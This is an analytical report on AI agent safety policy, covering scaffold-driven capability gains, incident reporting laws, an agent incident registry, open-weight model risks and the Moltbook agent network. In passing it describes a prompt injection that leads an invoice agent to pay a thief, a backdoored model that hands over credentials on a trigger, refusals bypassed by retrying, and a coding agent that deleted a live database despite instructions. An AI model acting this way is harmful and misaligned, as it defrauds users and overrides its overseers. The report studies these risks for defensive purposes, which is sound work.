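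A model may also build part of its own scaffold. In an outside harness called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize gave Astra a protected space to run code. For one game, the model wrote a maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards and another to check its predictions, so the harness's developers did not have to think of these tools. As models become able to do this, testers need to give them the permissions and time that a user might, because a more elaborate scaffold may add little.

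Training a model for one scaffold can also make it perform worse in others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. A later scaffold might weaken safe behaviour as well as ability. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed a bank's conduct rules. A Qwen model gave correct responses in 93.6% of cases when the scaffold included a reviewer, and in 82.1% when the model had to search for the rules. A test of capability alone would not detect this kind of change. The evidence that such effects differ between models was only suggestive (*p* = 0.07).

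### Margins before release

Davidson and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin by restricting a model before it reaches the level of ability that its developer considers dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. The 10% rule allows for scaffolds that try repeatedly. If attempts are independent and the scaffold can recognise success, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

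The size of the margin is hard to choose. A developer that wants to act before a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks would have to act at 45% if later scaffolds add 5 points, or at 30% if they add 20. Gains on software repairs or grid puzzles do not reliably predict gains on fraud or cyberattacks. A wide margin also restricts models that would have remained harmless. Once a model has passed the dangerous level, protection depends on the safeguards instead, and a new scaffold might weaken them by splitting a forbidden job into requests that look harmless.

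A developer needs a smaller margin if it elicits a model's capabilities well, which means finding the prompts, tools and scaffold that bring out the model's best performance. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest starting with the memory settings used in training, and Land's result suggests also running many attempts and mixing in rivals' models. Companies do not always do this well. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that an earlier assessment had involved "significant under-elicitation", but argued that the model was so far below the danger thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it past them. This is a reasonable defence of relying on a margin, but it weakens as models approach the thresholds.

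### Retests and narrower access

Repeated evaluation can detect gains that the developer did not foresee. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment once six months had passed or effective compute (a measure of training that also counts better methods) had grown more than fourfold. The time limit matters more for scaffolds built by outsiders, because their work does not increase the developer's training compute.

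*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and includes evaluation results and an assessment of overall risk. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has rules on the reports' timing and external review. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an external review.

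A report on an old model will show a new gain only if someone repeats the relevant tests with current scaffolds. Even then, if a scaffold appears at a random time within a six-month cycle, the next assessment is on average three months away. A developer could respond faster by also testing whenever a public benchmark shows a large jump for a model it has already released. This would have drawn attention to Land's system, though only seven weeks after he submitted it. Neither approach would detect a scaffold that a criminal keeps private.

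Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI could use the rewrite to specify how large a gain from an outside scaffold would lead it to reconsider a release.

Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. A provider can narrow access to a hosted model by limiting the rate of requests or withdrawing a feature. Davidson and colleagues suggest that combining such controls with monitoring of requests and replies could reduce the need for wide margins. Monitoring might also reveal a new scaffold before its maker publishes it, because the provider receives the prompts. Land's system would have been conspicuous because it made 14,106 attempts to call GPT-5.2 on its 120 public tasks, and rate limits and other errors caused all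 but 2,216 to fail. But Land still finished the run, and a legitimate company processing thousands of invoices might produce a similar pattern. Tight limits for everyone would obstruct that company, and a criminal could avoid them by spreading the work over several accounts and providers.

If the assistant's owner runs an open-weight model at home, the developer receives no prompts that would reveal a new scaffold and cannot slow or withdraw the model after a bad test result. Scaffolds may also matter more in this setting, because the models people run at home are often smaller. Liu and Han cite a study in which better management of a small model's limited memory nearly doubled its score. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer has to choose a margin that covers every scaffold anyone will later write for it.

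## Incident reporting and investigation

Some agents will fail in configurations that nobody tested, whatever safety margin the developer chooses. Incident reporting can keep the same failure from harming other people. If the owner of the invoice assistant loses €800 to the thief, a good report could lead the scaffold's maintainers to change how it handles new account numbers before other owners lose money.

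Turning an incident into a warning for others takes seven steps. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an agent was involved and find out whom to tell. The recipient has to classify the report. Then someone has to secure the logs, find the cause and warn others. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the rest, only 21% of incidents (0.8⁷) end in a warning.

### From a lost payment to a warning

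Suppose the assistant runs in a third-party framework on the owner's machine and calls a developer's model with an API key. Such a framework may have no monitor. The owner discovers the fraud three weeks after the payment, when the real supplier asks for its money. Even companies that monitor their own services depend on people to notice many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

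When an AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice, its part in the loss is easy to miss because the bank statement shows an ordinary transfer from the owner's account. The police may record an invoice fraud without learning that software made the payment. The owner knows, but may not mention it for fear of losing a refund under some banks' new terms for agents. If the payment order included an agent identifier, the bank would know that an agent had paid even if the owner didn't say so.

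If the assistant were the developer's own product, the owner could complain to one company. With a third-party framework, the owner could complain to the framework's maintainers, whoever wrote an accounting skill, the model provider or the bank, and each could plausibly blame someone else's component. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and argue that disclosure rules for providers do not solve it. The owner may also lack the technical knowledge to write a useful report, and Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help the public write one.

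Whoever receives the report has to decide what kind of event it describes. The bank may see an ordinary scam. A security researcher may see prompt injection, in which outside text, here the thief's email, redirects an agent. The framework's maintainers may see no fault, because the assistant did what its owner asked. No standard classification exists for deciding between these views. If the bank had stopped the payment, the event would not count as an incident under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition, which requires actual harm, although the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses.

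The evidence is on the owner's disk and the model provider's servers. An owner who deletes and reinstalls the assistant may destroy the memory files that explain the payment. The provider will delete its records on schedule unless someone asks it to keep them. A developer that runs the whole agent can decide on its own to preserve all the evidence.

Finding the cause requires several kinds of evidence. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan in which investigators look for system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as deceptive inputs, and errors such as misreading a request. In the invoice case, training may have made the model too trusting, the saved note may have led it to pay sooner, and it may have mistaken the new account number for a routine update. The developer can examine the training, but it needs the owner's files to examine the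 note, and it needs the exact prompt to examine the mistake. If the agent uses a third-party framework, there may be no single party that has all three kinds of evidence.

A developer can fix its own hosted product for every user at once. The maintainers of an open-source framework can publish a fixed version, but they may not know who runs the old one and cannot make them update. The model provider could block requests that resemble the fraud, but this would protect only the agents that use its service.

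### Eighty-four days

The case of the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, provides real dates for the early steps. The portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Discovery therefore took between 44 and 74 days, and notifying the government took another 10 to 40. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard between 4 August and 3 September. Such a rule shortens only the time between discovery and notice, which in this case was the shorter part of the delay.

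The delay also affects whether evidence survives. If a model provider had kept ordinary requests for 30 days, it would have deleted those from 18 June by about 18 July, two weeks before the earliest possible discovery. If it had kept them for six months, it would still have had them in December.

### Legal duties to report

Several laws require companies to report serious incidents. The table draws on the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53. For the European Union's AI Act, it draws mainly on Sidhu and colleagues and on *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026).

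| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authority, or the EU's AI Office if one company made both model and system | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 2 August 2026, but requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
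| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
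| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably 1 January 2027 |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. It is less clear when the duty to report incidents begins in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date, and the engrossed bill sets no later date for incident reports. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028.

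None of these duties appears to bind a hobbyist who runs an invoice assistant or someone who writes an open-source framework. New York and Illinois define a frontier developer as a person who trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "person" can be an individual, but hobbyists don't use enough computing to qualify. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. The framework's writer and the start-up that hosts 2,000 invoice assistants may never train a model.

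Article 73 could apply to a small company, because its scope depends on what a system is for. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent counts as high-risk if it falls under certain EU product-safety laws or is intended for one of eight areas, such as justice or access to education. Someone who sold an agent for selecting students might have to report its failures. An agent that pays invoices does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

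Even a frontier developer that learned of the €800 loss would not have to report it under the state laws. Three of the laws' four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Losses of €800 each would reach that threshold only if a thief deceived more than a million assistants and the state treated all the payments as one incident. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in met that definition.

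The New York and Illinois texts also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion is reasonable when a faulty payment tool sends money to the wrong account. But it gives a developer grounds to blame a third-party scaffold, and the developer may be the only party required to report.

New York can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Members of the public may report incidents in all three states. In New York and Illinois, officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

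These laws do little to warn other operators. Reports in New York and Illinois need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the contents of California's reports through records requests, and that even the versions sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed. California's yearly summaries begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. New York's summaries will contain only anonymised totals and other information that officials consider relevant, so an operator with the faulty configuration that caused an incident might learn of it a year late, without enough detail to recognise it.

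Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. The main argument for this, which Sidhu and colleagues note, is that harms that look minor alone can be severe in total, as thousands of €800 losses would be. The objection is that authorities could receive more reports than they can read. An EU aviation regulation that Pustozerova and colleagues point to offers a compromise. It combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects reporters from punishment. That approach would suit hobbyists better than a legal duty they had never heard of, as long as banks could not use an owner's report to refuse a refund.

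### What an investigator needs to know

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry to propose a 17-entry scheme for reporting compromised agents. A report on a simpler AI system can sometimes rely on one input and one output, but an agent's failure may build up over many steps, so the scheme includes a record of the whole sequence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems has fields for details such as a batch number and software versions. These details identify a product, but two assistants with the same version number can have different memories.

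The record should contain everything the agent read from and wrote to memory, and where each item came from. In the invoice case, investigators could then trace the account number used on Thursday to the email the assistant read on Monday. A version number is enough for a source with fixed versions, but if the agent can change its own memory, investigators need the contents as they were at the time.

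The scheme lists the tools the agent could use separately from the calls it made, with their arguments and results. An investigator can then tell whether the payment tool malfunctioned, the model entered the wrong account number, or the tool worked correctly but the agent had been deceived into ordering the payment. These faults need different fixes, but all three would look the same on a bank statement.

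The record should also have two entries for autonomy, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. A framework may be able to require approval for every payment, but the owner may have switched this off. If the owner approved the payment without reading it, the record should include that too, because improving the approval screen might help more than changing the model.

To understand permissions, an investigator needs to know whose identity the agent used for each tool call, who delegated the task and which credentials the agent presented. An assistant logged in as its owner can do whatever the owner can, while one with its own account may have a €1,000 limit. The record would show whether the bank failed to enforce a limit or never had one. For groups of agents, the scheme also includes their messages and the planned and actual division of work. Sometimes every component works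 as intended and the failure comes from their interaction, so testing them separately would not reproduce it.

Investigators can't fully reconstruct an agent's tool calls, memory changes and delegation afterwards, so the agent has to record them while it runs. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require those logs to include these events. Six months can also be too short. If a thief plants a false account number in an agent's memory in January for an insurance bill that arrives once a year, the company could lawfully delete the log of that change in July, and the agent would pay the thief the following January.

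A full record is itself a risk because it would contain private messages and credentials that could give a thief access to the owner's accounts. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between the evidence an operator should keep and the smaller part that a report should disclose. They also warn that a compromised agent could falsify its logs, and that someone might attack a company to force its secrets into an incident report. Tamper-resistant storage would help against falsified logs but not against such attacks.

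Experts proposed the 17 entries, but nobody has yet tested them on a set of real incidents, and the experts leave open which should be mandatory. The scheme is for attacks on agents, though Pustozerova and colleagues think their way of describing an agent could also be used for accidents. Few hobbyists would fill in such a form by hand, but a framework could record most of the entries by default, as OpenClaw already does for tool calls in its transcripts, and let the owner choose what to send.

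### 487 public cases

Until such reports exist, public sources are the main record of how agents fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, news reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a permanent number, a source the researchers retrieved and a supporting quotation.

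In one of the registry's records, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. In another, an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classifies the first as actual harm. It classifies the second as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. It also separates cases where the agent acted from cases where someone attacked the AI system or acted on its output.

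The two older collections cover AI in general.

| | Agent Incident Registry | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | An event, campaign or vulnerability | An incident, with public reports about it | An incident or hazard, from grouped news articles |
| Scope | Harm and demonstrated weaknesses involving agents | Alleged harm and near harm from any AI | Actual and potential harm from any AI |
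| Details of the agent's role, autonomy and tools | Required, with unknowns marked | Partly covered by optional classifications | Not required |

Public reports lack some of the evidence that Pustozerova and colleagues consider essential. The registry's sources don't show whether safeguards worked in 390 of the 487 cases, and the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked them while able to see the first person's choices, so nobody has measured how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

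The registry can still show what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a database while trying to do its job. A developer could turn the records of these failures into new tests.

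### Why counts do not give rates

Readers cannot estimate how often agents fail from the number of reports in the registry alone. If people run *N* sessions, a share *p* of them fail, and a share *d* of the failures become public, the expected number of reports is *Npd*, so estimating *p* also requires estimates of *N* and *d*.

Comparing failure rates from incident reports requires knowing how much each system was used and what share of its failures was reported. Suppose a database has 40 reports about one framework, which people used for 8 million sessions, and 10 about another, which they used for 100,000. If every failure was reported, the first framework failed 5 times per million sessions and the second 100 times. If only 1 in 10 failures in the first and 1 in 100 in the second were reported, the rates were 50 and 10,000 per million.

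The registry's mix of sources can easily make its figures misleading. Among cases in which a generative system acted, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. This does not mean that autonomy makes harm seven times as likely, because researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. Across all 336 cases in which a generative system acted, 24% involved actual harm, or 31% if the records from a single security website are excluded.

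Trends in incident reports are hard to interpret. If reports double in a year, agents may have become less safe, but people may also have used them twice as much or become more willing to report. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, which warns that its reports cannot establish the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of sessions for each framework, version, set of tools and permission level. For false payments, a better denominator would be the number of payments made by agents, because an assistant that only reads invoices cannot make a false payment. A model provider can count requests but may be unable to group them into sessions. A framework's maintainers may know how many people downloaded it but not how often they use it, and nobody has a count for open-weight models that people run at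 home.

The number of unreported failures is even harder to find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. If two independent databases listed 100 and 80 incidents, with 20 in common, the same method would suggest 100 × 80 / 20 = 400 incidents in total. But databases often draw on the same news reports. If that raised the overlap to 60, the estimate would fall to 133, though the true number had not changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicates among their own sources cannot be used to infer how many events went undisclosed.

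A random sample of operators would provide better evidence. Suppose 1,000 operators recorded 200,000 sessions in total and found 20 wrong payments, two of which had reached a public database. The failure rate would be about 100 per million sessions, and about one failure in ten would have become public. Both estimates would be rough with so few failures, especially the second. The sample could include people who run open-weight models at home, but it would miss failures the operators had not noticed, and criminals would be unlikely to take part.

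## Open-weight models and populations of mixed agents

After a developer fixes a fault that an incident report revealed, the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded still contain it.

### What publication makes permanent

Once the owner of the invoice assistant has saved an open-weight model's files, they can run the model without any connection to the developer. The developer therefore cannot monitor prompts, close an account or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these options as permanent, because people can copy the files, share them and remove the safeguards.

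Many of a closed model's safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans, are outside the model, so someone who downloaded the weights would not get them. Refusal training would be included because it changes the weights, but AISI writes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. Reversing it isn't always necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

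An honest owner of an open-weight model has no reason to remove a safeguard against thieves, such as resistance to agent hijacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found that it may resist agent hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. That resistance would help an assistant run at home, where no provider monitors it.

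The owner of an open-weight model could weaken its built-in protections by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA warning that fine-tuning or compressing a model can do this without making it worse at its tasks. Compression stores the model's numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, such as a laptop.

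Permanence also benefits businesses that build on open-weight models, since they need not worry that the developer will change the model or shut it down. When Anthropic closed Fable 5 in June, agents that used it had to switch models, while those running on downloaded models could carry on.

A developer can still stage access before it publishes a model's weights. On 14 August Z.ai said that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments first. Two weeks is long enough to find faults that appear quickly. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could use new findings to improve its own hosted service and later versions, but not the copies people had downloaded.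 It acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

### How long a head start lasts

While a developer restricts a closed model, other developers publish open-weight models that are nearly as capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It combines many benchmark scores into one index and measures how much earlier closed models reached the open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for cyberattacks, based on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can write exploits. The table's figure for CAISI is the time between the release dates of the models CAISI judged similar.

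| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

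AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its longest published test in 2026 simulates a company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, a better scaffold might shorten the lag.

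For a model that is good at cyberattacks, staged access mainly gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with it before attackers can download something equally capable. Claude Mythos Preview reached its first partners in early April, so the head start would have ended in early August if open models lagged by four months, or in early November if they lagged by seven. It lasted at least past early August. GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier, which, counting back from August, was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AISI had cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview represented.

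Defenders also need time to deliver fixes. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so defenders' head start protects only people who install the update in time.

For accidents, the benefit depends on whether lessons from one model apply to others. Suppose early users of a closed model discover that a popular accounting tool shows new account numbers without a warning. If tracing the fault takes two months, fixing it takes one, and most owners update the tool within another, the fix is in place after four months, just as comparable open-weight models arrive. If the fault instead lies in how the closed model was trained, those four months don't help someone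 who runs Qwen.

People who use their own hardware usually wait longer for the same capabilities. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware. A criminal who wants the strongest open-weight model without waiting may have to rent that hardware, and the cloud company would then know who the customer is.

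### Equal scores without equal safeguards

An open-weight model can be much further behind closed models on the hardest tasks than it is on average. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it never achieved the most severe result, running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 of the flaws. An attacker who needs that result gains little from a model that is only four months behind on average.

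The lower prices of open-weight models help attackers. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra attempts help with tasks that a model occasionally completes, but not with tasks it cannot do.

None of these lags measures safeguards, because the tests compare only what models can do. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking and on biology with possible military uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in ability but refused nothing, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

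Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model gains it in May. Until May, people can use the ability only through a provider that can block requests and ban accounts. After that, they can run the open-weight model themselves, without those controls. The controls depend on the provider running the model, so waiting another four months would not restore them.

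Closed models' safeguards also fail. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that broadly defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can block such a prompt for all users once they know about it.

### Defaults, skills and downloads

Someone who runs an open-weight model still gets the framework, skills and model files from outside suppliers. Each supplier can add a safeguard, but an operator who does not want it can bypass that supplier.

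| Measure | Who must cooperate | What an unwilling operator can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and identifiers on by default | The framework's maintainers, and services that check identifiers | The code that writes the log or signs requests |
| Scanning of shared skills | The registry that offers them | The registry, by writing skills or copying them from elsewhere |
| Checks on model files | Hosting sites, and developers who sign their files | The site, by getting a copy from another person |
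| Warnings | Whoever finds the fault, and operators who follow the news | The update |

A framework's default settings can cover agents that no model provider sees. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers could give every new installation its own signing key and make longer log retention the default.

One of OpenClaw's existing defaults shows how many users a default setting can affect. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the security company SecurityScorecard that over 15,200 OpenClaw control panels were exposed to the internet because the software accepted connections from any network by default. Presumably few of the owners wanted this. If logging were on by default, it would likewise stay on for people running agents at home who had never thought about it.

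A longer log also exposes more data if it is stolen. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts persistent local storage among the system's privacy problems. The maintainers could reduce the risk by encrypting old logs. They cannot stop a criminal from deleting the logging code, since anyone can change it, but an honest owner has no reason to delete it.

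Jin and colleagues describe how an attacker could publish a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and wait for owners to install it. The registry held at least 5,705 skills in early 2026. One study that Weidener and colleagues review tested 131 of the registry's skills and found weaknesses at several stages, including when the agent called tools and when it retrieved memories. Its researchers chose those skills because they looked threatening, so 131 is not an estimate of how common bad skills are.

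A registry can scan a skill's code for known malware, have a model read its instructions, and then refuse the skill or warn users. These checks do not cover harm that arises when a harmless skill happens to combine badly with an agent's memory file, which Nöther and colleagues found easy to produce. They also do not cover instructions that the skill downloads later. For example, the skill for joining Moltbook, a social network for agents, tells the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it, and that file can change after the skill is scanned.

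Sites that distribute models can check whether a file is the one its developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise doing this with cryptographic signatures before testing how a model behaves, because tests can miss a hidden change. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this risk by altering a small Qwen model with a public dataset and a rented chip. When the altered model ran in OpenAI's Codex and encountered a secret trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. In another experiment, described by Help Net Security, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

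A signature would expose a copy that someone had altered in this way and passed off as the original, but not a backdoor that the developer put there. Compressing a model to run on laptops also changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches, and the laptop's owner has to trust whoever compressed it.

Removing a model from a site prevents new downloads there but leaves existing copies. Khawam (2026) makes a similar point about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and thinks they can still work only at the right chokepoints. Another option is to intervene at the companies that run open-weight models for customers, which include Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks (Manhattan Institute, *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*). These companies could monitor the prompts they receive, but competition pushes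 their prices towards the cost of computing, which leaves little money for investigators.

A warning about a flaw in a released model helps only if it reaches the people running that model. A company may have staff who follow security notices, while an individual who owns an AI assistant may not know which model version it runs. A warning can also help thieves, for instance if it quotes the phrase that makes a model pay any invoice. Operators who read the warning can switch models or add a local safeguard. Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier, screens text against rules written in ordinary language, so an owner could use it to check payment orders without sending them to anyone.

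### What Moltbook's operators could observe

Agents built on different models already meet on shared platforms. Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a network on which agents post, comment and vote while people may only read. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw. A developer that hosts the model for some of these agents receives the posts that model reads and writes. Moltbook's operators receive posts from every agent on the network, including those whose models run on users' own computers.

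Weidener and colleagues found that six studies appeared within two weeks of the launch. One was the test of 131 skills, and the others were by Riegler and Gautam, Manik and Wang, Jiang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Eziz. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues later collected a much larger dataset over 40 days for *Form Without Function* (2026).

| Study | Data | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
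| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first 72 hours | 506 prompt injection attacks; 19.3% of content concerned cryptocurrency |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents | 18.4% of posts urged some action, and these drew more replies that enforced norms |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,411 posts | 93% of technology content was safe, but only 40% of political content |
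| Lin and colleagues | 12,758 communities | Some copied human interests; others concerned being an AI |
| Eziz | Comment threads, compared with Reddit | Most comments got no reply; the rest got one within seconds |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments | 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads |

Manik and Wang found that toxic replies were rare, whereas Jiang and colleagues classed two-thirds of the content at peak times as harmful. These results are hard to compare because the first study searched for words from a list and the second rated posts on a five-level scale.

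Zerhoudi and colleagues learned most from the instructions file that agents fetch from Moltbook's server. They identified six changes across 41 archived copies and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each. Limits on posting changed behaviour immediately. Advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until the platform made it a step in the agents' checklist. A redesign at the start of March halved the number of posts per day. The study had no comparison group, and the number of agents was also changing, but such abrupt shifts are hard to explain without the platform's changes.

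A single developer could easily have misread that drop. Anthropic, for example, might have seen its model posting less and suspected a recent update. Moltbook's operators had data on the whole population, so they could see that agents on other models had slowed down on the same day. The result also matters for framework defaults, because instructing an agent to identify itself may have no effect, whereas code that signs each request works whatever the model does.

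Whoever controls the fetched file has great power over the agents. Moltbook could use it to warn them about a fraud within half an hour, but a thief who took over the server could also use it to tell them all to pay him.

It is unclear how many Moltbook accounts were autonomous agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that these had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 accounts each, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 accounts that had posted anything, 8% of the claimed total. Even those accounts may not have been autonomous, because owners can tell an agent what to write and a person can post through the same interface as an agent. Accounts that reply within seconds at all hours are probably run by software,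 but that software may be a simple script.

Moltbook's operators also cannot see an agent's memory, its prompt or what it does elsewhere. If a post persuades an invoice assistant to pay a thief, they may have a record of the assistant fetching the post, but not of the payment, which takes place at the bank. Much of what was visible also drew no response. Agents published API keys and login tokens, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that these stayed up because the voting that was supposed to filter content did not work. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

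### Sharing data between providers

Chan and colleagues warn that agents could enter feedback loops like those between trading programs in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. If the agents use different models, a model provider can only partly investigate such a loop, because it receives the messages its own customers' agents exchange with others but not the other agents' memory or tool calls.

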